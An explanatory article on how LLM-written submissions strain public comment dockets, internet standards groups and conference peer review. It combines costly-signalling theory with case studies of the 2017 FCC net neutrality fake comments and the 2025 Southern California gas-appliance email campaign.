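# AI-generated submissions to public comment dockets, standards bodies and peer review

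## How comment dockets, standards bodies and peer review take in submissions

AI-generated submissions are public comments, technical proposals and research papers written wholly or mostly by software and sent to bodies that take written input from outsiders. The software is nearly always a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes and analyses text on request. Government agencies collect comments on the rules they propose. Standards bodies collect drafts and objections to them. One such body is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the specifications that let network equipment from different makers work together. Scientific conferences collect papers. All of these bodies set the outlines of their procedures when a competent page of argument still took an hour or more to write.

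Anyone, or almost anyone, can submit to these venues, but only a few people can judge the submissions: officials who know the regulation, regular members of the working group, or researchers in the subfield. A decision's authority rests largely on the belief that these people read what was submitted. The administrative-law scholar Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, counts this among the reasons for making agencies answer their critics, since someone who loses is at least entitled to an explanation. Standards groups and conferences make their participants much the same promise, though they mostly work without a statute. The venues differ in how much work each submission obliges someone to do, which probably matters as much as the number of submissions.

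### Rulemaking in the United States

Congress often writes statutes in broad terms and leaves an agency to fill in the detail with binding rules. The usual procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with the legal authority for the rule, the agency's reasoning and normally the full text. If the rule is significant because of its economic effects or the policy questions it raises, the White House's regulatory review office may have reviewed a draft before publication. The agency also keeps a docket, the public file of documents and comments for that rule.

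Most agencies take comments through the website Regulations.gov. The comment period usually runs 30 to 60 days, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), though an agency may allow 180 days or more for a complicated rule. The agency may also extend or reopen the period, hold hearings, or add a second round in which people respond to each other's comments. It can generally ignore late comments. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced on the National Archives' website, entitles "interested persons" to submit "written data, views, or arguments", and in practice anyone may comment.

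Considering and answering comments takes an agency more work than receiving them. The text of the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that the agency consider the comments and publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, but courts have required more. For decades judges treated a failure to answer serious criticism as a sign that a rule was arbitrary, and in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court described considering and responding to significant comments as a required step in the procedure itself. Agencies publish their responses in the preamble to the final rule.

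Levin reports that courts commonly treat a comment as significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies need not reply to comments that are obscure or purely speculative, or to a point buried in a long advocacy document. Beyond that, it is hard to tell which comments require a reply. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about the same comment, from the New York Land Conservancy, on a tax regulation. The Eleventh Circuit held that the Treasury had answered it too curtly, while the Sixth Circuit held that it was too general to need an answer.

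An agency can lose a rule because it missed a comment. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal plan against air pollution that drifts across state lines. The majority thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one objection, about whether the plan would still be cost-effective with fewer states in it. Four dissenting justices replied that only one comment in a voluminous set of filings had raised the point, and had done so ambiguously. If the dissenters read the docket correctly, agency staff have to go through every comment to find the few they must answer.

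The Office of the Federal Register explains that an agency may not base its final rule on how many comments supported or opposed it, and must reason from the record of data, expert opinion and argument. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells the public in its *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* that the "comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. The NRC also says that public support or opposition "may help guide" policy, so a large campaign is not necessarily wasted effort, though repeating an argument does not give the agency more arguments to answer.

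Agencies issue many rules without a comment stage. An agency may skip it for "good cause", such as in an emergency, and the Act exempts several categories of rules outright, including those about grants and benefits. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, argue that agencies have lately stretched these exceptions. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had not gone through notice and comment. Any pressure that AI puts on dockets therefore comes when agencies are already using them less for other reasons.

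Agencies also use a shortened process, the direct final rule, for changes they expect nobody to oppose. The rule takes effect on a set date unless the agency receives a substantive adverse comment, in which case it has to withdraw the rule. Because a single comment can change the outcome, a critic who can produce a plausible objection in a minute has more leverage than in an ordinary docket.

### Internet and web standards

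The IETF has no members. People take part as individuals, by writing to a mailing list or attending a meeting, and working groups must conduct their business in public. These rules are set out in *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026), a revision that was still a draft in July 2026. A working group is a committee with a charter for one fairly narrow job. Its chairs run the discussion, and it takes its final decisions on the mailing list.

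A proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its author updates it. Anyone may post one, but doing so gives the proposal no standing. *Just because it's an Internet-Draft doesn't mean anything... at all* (Kumari, 2025) makes this point and is itself an Internet-Draft, which had reached revision 23 by October 2025.

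A draft starts to matter when a working group adopts it as the base for its own document. *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) describes this as the most common way for a group to start one. Farrel wrote in the last draft of that text that adoption has to represent the group's rough consensus. Opinions differ on how formal the process should be. In an October 2025 message to the chairs' mailing list, one participant objected to making a formal "call for adoption" compulsory and thought a chair should be able to take on an uncontroversial draft without one. Before adoption, nobody has to read the draft. The IETF can therefore filter submissions with little effort, which agencies cannot do, though people still have to look at a draft before deciding to ignore it.

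After adoption, the group debates and revises the text, and the chair issues a "last call" for remaining objections. There is then a last call for the wider IETF, after which a steering group of area directors approves the document for publication in the RFC series, where the internet's standards appear. The IETF counted 3,274 Internet-Drafts in 2025, along with 143,903 mailing-list messages from 4,457 people. It published 208 RFCs that year. Volunteers, many of them on an employer's time, do most of the reading.

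The IETF decides by rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the chair has to judge whether the group has really considered and answered each technical objection, regardless of how many people hold it. If a hundred participants declare a protocol ready, but five say it will congest the network and nobody has an answer, there is no consensus. The chair has this duty even if the objector took no other part in the work and then disappeared.

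In one of Resnick's examples, a participant loses an argument about an algorithm and recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues at the same company, to post in support of it. The chair replies to each of them with the reasons the group has already given and asks whether they know of anything that counts against those reasons. None of them answer, because they thought they were voting. The chair may then declare rough consensus despite the hundred objectors. Resnick calls this case degenerate and admits that it would be very hard to sort out on appeal, but it shows that the defence against "vote stuffing" is to ask a question that someone who does not understand the subject cannot answer.

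The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises the languages and interfaces behind web pages, has more restricted working groups but is about as open to outside contributions. Its working groups consist of people appointed by paying member organisations, along with some invited experts. Outsiders can join its community groups free of charge and write proposals that a working group may later take up. Anyone can also read the drafts and file issues against them, now mostly on the code-hosting site GitHub. Before a specification can advance, the working group has to show that it has replied publicly and substantively to the issues people raised. In both bodies, then, an outsider who raises a technical point can create work for a group of specialists. W3C chairs also look for consensus, defined as substantial support with no sustained objection, and may hold a vote if they can't reach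 it.

### A machine-learning conference

Machine-learning researchers publish their main results at conferences, the best known of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The procedure varies slightly between them. Authors upload an anonymous paper of eight to ten pages, plus appendices, by a fixed deadline. The organisers check it for length, anonymity and fit, and may reject it without full review (a "desk rejection"). Matching software then compares each remaining paper with the reviewers' own publications, reviewers say which papers they would like to take, and each paper goes to three or more of them.

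Reviewers have a few weeks to write an assessment, give a score, and state how confident they are in it. The authors reply, sometimes with new experiments, and the reviewers may change their minds. An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers, leads the discussion and writes a recommendation. The scores influence this recommendation, but an area chair can go against the average if they give a reason. Senior area chairs compare decisions across batches, and the programme chairs make the final selection, which in recent years has been roughly a quarter of submissions. Hardly anyone is paid for this work, and many reviewers are doctoral students.

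A conference is in one respect more exposed than a docket, because it must decide on each submission separately. Comments on a docket concern someone else's document, so an official can group a thousand similar ones and answer them together. Two similar papers still need two sets of reviews, and every paper that passes the desk check takes several people hours to review, whatever its quality. Many authors revise their rejected papers and submit them to another conference, where new reviewers start over.

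### Four things that people confuse

People who complain about "fake" or "bot" submissions often conflate largely unrelated practices. The vocabulary comes from rulemaking, mainly from *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

A mass comment campaign produces many identical or nearly identical comments. For example, a union or conservation group writes a letter and asks its supporters to send it. The senders are real people who agree with the letter.

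A computer-generated comment is one whose text software produced, whoever submitted it. One such comment is enough to count; there need be no campaign.

A falsely attributed comment is submitted under the name of a person who did not submit or approve it. A human with a list of names can type these by hand. Balla and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, call them "malattributed" and cite the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 docket on net neutrality as a case that included mass, automated and falsely attributed comments.

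Some people write their submissions with AI help. For example, a researcher has an LLM correct the English in a paper, or a shop owner dictates complaints about a rule and has the model put them in order. The person provides the content, reads the result and takes responsibility for it.

These labels describe different properties: how many copies exist, where the wording came from, and whether the submitter's name is real. One comment can fall under several of them, and the line between computer-generated and AI-assisted text is blurred. *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the think tank Brookings written when ChatGPT was new, gives an example. Someone asks the chatbot for a comment in favour of a fireworks rule, on the ground that fireworks can be traumatic for small children and pets, and it writes the whole comment from that reason. A parent who holds that view has done nothing dishonest,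 and an agency would learn as much from the comment as from a handwritten one. So even an accurate count of the AI-written comments in a docket does not show how many are fraudulent.

The law is also unclear. Brookings contributors read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring only that a "person" submit the comment, no matter who or what drafted it. The study for the Administrative Conference of the United States left open whether the phrase "interested persons" poses a problem for comments that software both writes and files.

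### What changed with LLMs and agents

Form letters are easy to handle because every copy is the same, so agencies can group them with software and answer each group with one reply. Comments from a simple bot that fills in a template are not much harder. By late 2026 an LLM could give every comment different wording, a new structure and a new personal story, which Brookings' contributors had expected to strain the grouping tools. It could also read a whole proposal or Internet-Draft and object to particular clauses, with figures, so that the result at least looked like a comment that needs an answer. Resnick's chair, who writes to a hundred recruits and hears nothing, would now get a hundred fluent technical replies and have to work out whether any of them contained a new point. An LLM can also run as an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser and an email account to carry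 out a long task without someone approving each step. An agent can watch for new proposals, write and submit comments, and deal with the follow-up, all with no person present. Brookings' contributors had taken some comfort from the CAPTCHA on Regulations.gov, since it meant that anyone flooding the web form would have to do so by hand, but it is much less reassuring once software can work an ordinary browser.

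## Why cheap writing strains review: the theory

The effort of writing a submission worked like an entry requirement, although no venue ever made it one. It kept the number of submissions down and gave readers some evidence that the author cared about the matter and knew something about it. LLMs have reduced the effort of writing a submission far more than the effort of judging whether it is any good.

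Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, makes this argument for science. Bad papers existed long before AI, and peer review exists partly to filter them out. In Ma's view, the filter worked because a plausible paper took a lot of work to produce. A research community can keep up only while checking every paper takes no more hours than its members have. A writer lays out an argument once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to take it apart, find the evidence for each claim and work out the unstated assumptions. If the writer skipped that thinking and let a model write the prose, readers have to do it instead. The W3C calls this "second-hand burdening".

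The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) describe the same thing well outside science. Their essay *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, first published in The Conversation on 5 February 2026, starts with Clarkesworld, a science-fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. Many submitters had apparently pasted its guidelines into a chatbot and sent in the result. The essay then turns to newspapers, courts and legislatures, all of which had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) generalises further, to an economy in which the cost of automating work falls exponentially while human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall.

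Ma doubts that better AI will be enough to fix this, even if better models write fewer bad papers and catch more errors. People who profit from publication counts can keep using worse models. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, and a better checker still has to go through each of them. The point about checkers seems weaker if software can do the checking with hardly any human time. The software's verdicts would then have to be good enough to act on, and their quality varies a lot between fields.

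### Effort as evidence

The idea that the difficulty of doing something can convey information comes from economics, where the standard reference is Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring. In the model, an employer cannot see an applicant's ability but can see whether they have a qualification. If the qualification is easier for able people to get, it can show the employer who is able, even if the course taught nothing useful. This requires only that the qualification be worth the effort for able applicants and not for others.

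To apply this to submissions, suppose any author would work up to 10 hours to get a submission accepted, and a careful-looking draft takes a strong author 4 hours and a weak author 12. Only the strong author submits, so a reader can trust a careful-looking draft without understanding it. Now suppose an LLM cuts both times by three quarters, to 1 hour and 3 hours. The weak author still needs three times as long, but both authors now submit, so the reader can no longer tell them apart by how careful the draft looks.

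Administrative law has a version of this argument. Under "hard look" review, American judges examine whether an agency has adequately explained a rule, although they often can't follow the science behind it. Critics call this theatre, but Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, replies that the explanation can inform even a judge who understands none of it, because writing it took the agency a lot of effort.

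In one of Stephenson's examples, the workplace-safety regulator OSHA is considering a limit on a pollutant. The limit will save between 0 and 20 lives, with every number equally likely as far as the court knows. OSHA knows the true figure and thinks the rule is worthwhile above 12 lives, but the court will uphold it only if it expects the rule to save at least 18. If OSHA adopts the rule, the court can infer that the figure is between 12 and 20, so it expects 16, which is too few. If OSHA also files a long, detailed record, the court can see that compiling it took resources that the agency values as much as saving four lives. OSHA would not have used those resources unless the rule saved at least 16 lives, so the court now expects 18 and upholds the rule.

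An official reading a public comment is in much the same position as this judge, with the commenter in OSHA's place. The argument assumes that a rule worth more to the agency is also, on average, worth more to the court, and that the court can roughly tell how much effort went into the record. Stephenson thinks a judge can distinguish thousands of hours of skilled work from something that interns "slapped together in a couple of days", but concedes that the signal gets weaker as judges get worse at this. An official now has little idea whether a fluent 20-page comment took a month or a minute to write.

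Making writing easier need not destroy the signal if readers know about it. Stephenson expects an agency that gets better at producing records to benefit only until the court notices, after which the agency has to produce even more impressive ones. In the invented example, a venue could bring the costs back to 4 and 12 by demanding drafts four times as elaborate, but someone would then have to read them.

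Achim (2026) models peer review in *The Verification Bottleneck*. In the model, an editor sees how ambitious a paper is but not how good, and decides how deeply reviewers should examine it. Ambition deters weak imitators because ambitious papers are harder for them to produce than for strong authors, but it also gives reviewers more to check. As research gets easier to produce, papers must be more ambitious to deter imitators, until checking them would take more time than reviewers have. The editor then has to treat strong and weak authors more alike. Past some point, making research easier to produce no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions.

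Achim also finds that making papers easier to produce would not reduce verified knowledge if the editor could see quality directly, so in this model the damage occurs because the editor can't. Part of the predicted decline depends on reviewers volunteering less time as the papers they receive get worse. That is plausible for conferences and perhaps for the IETF, but agency staff are paid to read the docket and can't easily withdraw.

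There is some evidence that LLMs have broken a signal of this kind. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how long applicants spent on job proposals on a freelancing platform. Before LLMs, applicants who spent longer wrote proposals that gave a stronger signal. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, more time went with a weaker signal, although their average signal was higher at every level of effort. More than three quarters of the pre-LLM applicants spent under two minutes, which suggests that a signal can depend on very little effort. People who never wrote long comments may therefore also lose a way to show that they mean what they say.

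### Authors who screen themselves

Cost also makes people judge their own work before they send it. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models authors who have a rough idea of how good their manuscript is. Submitting it to an elite journal costs an author c, and acceptance is worth v, so an author submits only if the chance of acceptance is at least c/v. If acceptance is worth five times the cost, authors with less than a one-in-five chance don't submit. If the cost is halved, that threshold falls to one in ten.

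When submissions increase, editors have to overwork their best reviewers or use worse ones, so reviews become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, which encourages more authors to submit. Because of this feedback loop, the load rises more than easier writing alone would explain, and takes longer to fall after a temporary surge.

LLMs fit this model imperfectly. It assumes the manuscripts already exist, and c includes the delay before an author can publish elsewhere, which LLMs don't shorten. The loop also requires authors who want acceptance and lose something if they fail. Public comments, by contrast, are free to file, and nobody is penalized for sending a useless one. Almost all the self-screening in a docket must therefore have come from the effort of writing, so dockets may have had more screening to lose.

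### A hundred hours of reading

A hypothetical standards group has 100 hours a month for reading drafts, and a careful reading takes 2 hours. If it receives 40 drafts a month, it can spend two and a half hours on each. If it receives 120 and divides the time equally, each gets 50 minutes, which is too little for a careful reading.

The group could instead give every draft a 15-minute look and read only the promising ones in full. The quick looks would take 30 hours, leaving 70 hours for 35 full readings. Suppose 20 of the original 40 drafts deserve a full reading and the 80 additional ones are all weak. The number of deserving drafts the group reads in full then depends on how well people can judge a draft in 15 minutes.

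| Quality of the 15-minute triage | Good drafts read in full | Good drafts missed | Weak drafts read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | about 6 | about 14 | about 29 |
| Catches half of the good drafts | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Catches four in five | 16 | 4 | 19 |
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 15 |

Triage takes 30 hours that the group could otherwise spend on full reads. Without it, the group could pick 50 drafts by lottery and read those in full, which would reach about 8 of the 20 good ones. Triage that catches fewer than about 42% of the good drafts is therefore worse than a lottery. Triage also takes longer as the number of drafts grows. At 240 drafts, even perfect triage leaves only just enough time to read the 20 good ones, and at 400 the quick looks take all 100 hours.

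It is fairly unclear how accurate real triage is. *Desk Rejection Decisions* (Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, 2026) compared the three editors-in-chief of a public health journal, who independently decided whether to send 30 new manuscripts to reviewers. All three agreed on 43%, against about 27% expected by chance given how often each editor rejected papers. Second opinions raised full agreement to 67%, and most of the disputes were about soft criteria such as novelty. The sample is small, only one editor's decisions were real, and editors can agree and still be wrong. Still, if each manuscript had a right answer, more than half were initially misjudged by at least one experienced editor.

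*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. It simulates a conference where researchers first sort short summaries, about ten an hour, and only some papers go on to full review. Even if judging a summary is three times as noisy as a full review, papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% still get into the conference about 86% of the time. But nobody has measured how noisy such judgements are, and the simulation contains no low-effort submissions, which matter most here.

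### The people the old barrier kept out

Effort was a bad filter for many people, although the argument so far treats it as a useful one. A strong researcher who writes English slowly may need as much effort (12) to produce a careful-looking draft as the weak author in the earlier example, and may decide not to submit for reasons unrelated to the research. A clinic with four employees may know why a proposed reporting rule won't work but have nobody with a free week to explain it in writing. A trade association has lawyers to write its comments, so a polished one shows both that its members care and that they have money.

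LLMs remove much of this handicap. Schneier and Sanders point out that well-funded scientists have long hired people to help write their papers, and that many authors whose first language isn't English had to pay for such help. The rich and powerful could likewise hire writers to put their opinions into persuasive prose. Schneier and Sanders welcome AI that offers the same service to everyone, but object to fraud, such as a lobbyist generating many letters and passing them off as the views of separate citizens. On this view, an agency that discouraged AI-assisted comments would preserve the advantage of participants who can pay for writing help.

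AI-written work may also be good. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies, with code and data, in twelve weeks. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour and on how well the measurements supported the claims, but lower on novelty and significance. If 20 of the 80 additional drafts in the reading example were good, there would be 40 good drafts in all. A triage that caught only 60% of them would get 24 a full reading, compared with 20 before the additional drafts arrived. The group would be better off, though 16 good drafts would go unread.

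More submissions don't automatically mean more work per reader either. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated a research community in which the number of researchers grew. After ten years, the average load was 2.07 reviews per active reviewer, compared with 2.25 in the baseline, because the newcomers reviewed papers too. In an older model, described in *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review*, journal quality rises with submissions until the system is saturated. These results are reassuring if AI brings in new people who also review, but less so if the same people each submit three times as much.

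The harder problem for the access argument is that being able to submit work does not guarantee readers. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. They know the author's reputation, which is the probability p that the paper is correct. Using a correct paper is worth V, using a wrong one does damage D, and checking takes attention worth c. Checking is worthwhile only if pV and (1 − p)D are both at least c. With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, readers check authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9. If many more papers make attention scarcer and raise c to 0.5, they check only those between 0.5 and 0.75. When c reaches two thirds, they check nobody, trust authors with reputations above two thirds and ignore everyone else.

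Unknown authors as a group are then less likely to have a given paper read than when writing took more effort. Kuhle shows that they gain readers only if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper by a larger proportion than the effort needed to write one. Referees do seem to rely on authors' names. In an experiment Kuhle cites, 23% of referees wanted to reject a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate author, and 65% when it listed only its junior author. Agencies have less freedom to ration attention this way, since they must still answer a significant comment from an unknown person.

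The access argument is therefore a good reason not to bring back the old barrier. Submission fees would be a crude substitute because, as Bergstrom and Gross note, they favour authors whose institutions can pay. But widening access doesn't give reviewers more time to read, and without more time they may leave the newcomers' submissions unread.

### Where checking is cheap too

Mathematics comes closest to escaping the problem. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. If a proof passes, the reader needn't trust the author or follow the argument, but still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. Ma describes a planning tool for such projects, leanblueprint, which splits a long proof into a graph of small statements and records which ones Lean has checked. In the formalisation of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture,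 many people, including non-experts, could work on separate pieces. If thousands of proofs were submitted, Lean would reject the false ones using only some computer time, but someone would still have to decide which of the correct ones were worth reading.

Most submissions to the other venues have nothing comparable to a formal statement. A comment might say that a safety rule will cost each small foundry $40,000 a year and that this is unfair. The figure is a forecast about firms that have not complied yet, and no program can settle what is fair. Software can check parts of a protocol design. It can test whether a message format is ambiguous, or prove that an idealised key exchange keeps its secret, but it can't prove that operators will deploy the design or that it will work properly on a network whose traffic nobody can describe exactly. Objections on these last two points can hold up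 a working group for months.

For ordinary research papers, theorists disagree about which part of checking will still take a lot of work. Ma thinks it is validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims, since a reviewer can often get a first idea of novelty and significance from the abstract. Bichler and Gopal expect AI to increasingly take over the technical checking, leaving accountable experts to decide what is significant. They assume only that someone has to answer for that judgement, not that people judge significance better than AI does.

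The answer probably depends on what authors submit. In a journal that the 936 agents founded, referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so they could barely tell the two apart. Software can do better if it has the code and data and can trace each reported number to its source. This favours Ma's view for papers that are only prose, and Bichler and Gopal's for papers that come with code and data.

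Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a graph of its claims, evidence and assumptions that shows which supports which. A reviewer could then examine one claim without reconstructing the whole argument, and simple software could flag a claim with no evidence attached. The author would structure the argument once so that later readers wouldn't have to. Nobody has yet tested how much time this saves. Ma admits that people could generate a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose, and also expects AI agents to do much of the structuring. A blueprint would therefore be weak evidence of an author's effort too, and its value would have to come from making mistakes easier to find.

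### What the theory predicts

If the argument is right, submissions should rise, most steeply where writing was the main obstacle. A rise on its own is weak evidence, because the number of papers was growing long before ChatGPT. An increase in how much the same people each submit would be stronger evidence.

Well-written submissions used to be better on average, but the theory also predicts that this link will weaken or even reverse. Achim reports that this has already happened among LLM-assisted manuscripts. If fluent writing still indicated good work as reliably as before, the signalling part of the theory would be wrong, regardless of how the number of submissions changed.

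Human reading time per submission should fall unless venues find more readers or turn submissions away. Where venues triage, an average could hide this, since a few drafts may still get two hours while most get fifteen minutes. Shorter reading is harmless if better tools let people check faster, so reading time has to be measured together with the quality of decisions. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) assumes that reviews get noisier as each reviewer's load grows, and supports this with estimates from submissions to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025. If tools were making up for the lost time, two reviewers of the same paper should agree about as often as before.

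## Investigations of comment campaigns on public dockets

Commenting in bulk was already very cheap before LLMs. In 2017 a US broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments to a federal agency, or about 50 cents a comment. Investigators later concluded that all 8.5 million were fake. More recently, officials and campaigners in California and Washington State have complained of similar campaigns using AI. They have fairly good evidence of impersonation but much weaker evidence that AI was used.

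### The net neutrality docket of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The agency received 21.7 million online comments between 27 April and 30 August, according to the Pew Research Center, compared with nearly 4 million submissions of all kinds in its 2014 consultation on the subject.

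The New York Attorney General's office published its findings in May 2021, more than three years after the repeal of the net neutrality rules. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported for the Associated Press that the office judged nearly 18 million of the docket's 22 million comments to be fake. Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had paid for the 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California had submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it. The office did not identify the source of another 1.6 million opposing comments, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the US.

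Broadband for America relied on lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's names and contact details. Its money could pass through several firms before reaching them. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes one chain in which a political consultancy hired a second company, which hired a small Californian advertising firm that BuzzFeed News identified as LCX Digital. The firm had offered to place online advertisements and collect consent from people who responded. It claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed, but none had. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records stolen in a data breach and posted online in 2016, and had taken most of the rest from information it supplied for comments in another FCC proceeding a year earlier.

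Journalists had uncovered much of this by 2019, partly from the wording of the comments. Inverse's *Fake net neutrality remarks* explains that the data scientist Jeff Kao had found at least 1.3 million comments that looked different but came from a single template with small variations in key phrases. The reporter Jeremy Singer-Vine told the Center for Public Integrity that these made up a large part of a batch of 1.9 million, in which 94% of the email addresses belonged to victims of one data breach. Supporters recruited through advertisements would be unlikely to match a list of hacking victims so closely. Media Bridge, a firm that had posted comments of this kind, denied fraud. Its lawyer told BuzzFeed News that it had submitted its comments without hiding its identity and had given contact details in case of problems.

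If an LLM had written each comment afresh, Kao would have had no template to find. The names on the comments would still have matched the stolen list, whatever the text said.

The Attorney General's office said that the campaign's organisers had ignored red flags, but it found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law. It settled with the lead generators instead. In 2021 Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence agreed to change their practices and pay a combined $4.4 million. Fluent was responsible for about 4.8 million fraudulent comments. LCX and two other firms settled in 2023 for a total of $615,000, based on the amounts listed in Insurance Journal (2023). The investigation and settlements did not affect the repeal. New York's Attorney General had asked the FCC in 2017 to wait for the investigation, but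 the FCC went ahead, as Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People* recounts.

### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules, developed over nearly two years, that were meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising to 90% by 2036, and put a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote, compared with fewer than ten comments for an ordinary agenda item.

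The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that markets itself as an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The investigation also appeared in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored magazine article. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. Klink did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

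Nobody disputes that the emails came through CiviClick, but people disagree about whether the residents named on them had agreed to send them and whether AI wrote them.

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the people named to check whether they had consented. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent letters and three had no knowledge of them, a district spokesperson told Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, an article for the news site Canary Media. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch from so few answers.

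An opinion piece on ArcaMax is less cautious, reporting that "a majority of respondents" denied submitting the comments. This is true, but only five people responded, and three of them denied it. Even if those five were a random sample of everyone named, three denials would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because the other 167 people did not answer. Assuming that everyone who replied remembered correctly, the district learned only that at least 3 and at most 170 of the 172 people named knew nothing about the comments submitted under their names.

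To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, the district would need roughly 100 answers. At the same response rate, it would have to email about 3,400 people. That is manageable, but the people who answered might differ from those who didn't. Someone who learns of an impersonation may be angry enough to reply, or may mistake the agency's message for another scam.

Staff also noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and that several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address. Neither is strong evidence of how the text was produced. The misplaced thanks could come from a careless template as easily as from a language model, and the platform might use a shared address to forward letters for its users.

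The evidence that the campaign used AI is even weaker. The Government Technology headline calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick did not answer the newspaper's questions at first, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later told the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that the company had not used AI in this campaign. He confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, was "highly skeptical" of the denial and wanted a formal investigation. In June 2026, Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* said more cautiously that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails.

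Clevinger had described the campaign differently in the trade press, as hard work in which the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 of them sent a message, or fewer if some people wrote in both rounds of the campaign. That seems achievable for an honest campaign. But LCX had also claimed that its 1.5 million names came from successful outreach, so a vendor's own account isn't enough to show whether a campaign was honest.

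It is also hard to tell how much the emails affected the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in the sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". As a consultant, Klink had a business interest in saying so. The board was also under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would face a legal challenge. About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost of new appliances. The rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way, so the emails could have changed the outcome by persuading only a few people.

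California Environmental Voters and other groups asked the state's Attorney General and the Los Angeles District Attorney to investigate. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the case, around March 2026. Nastri told the board that month that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check of the comments and a secure portal for future ones. The rules went back to a committee, with no date for another vote.

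Residents can also look up their names on an unsigned website, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, which searches comments that its operators obtained from public records. The site lists Swing Strategies, a Sacramento firm, alongside CiviClick as a main bulk submitter of comments on residents' behalf. A search can reveal an impersonation, but it can't show whether AI wrote the comment.

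### The Bay Area and North Carolina

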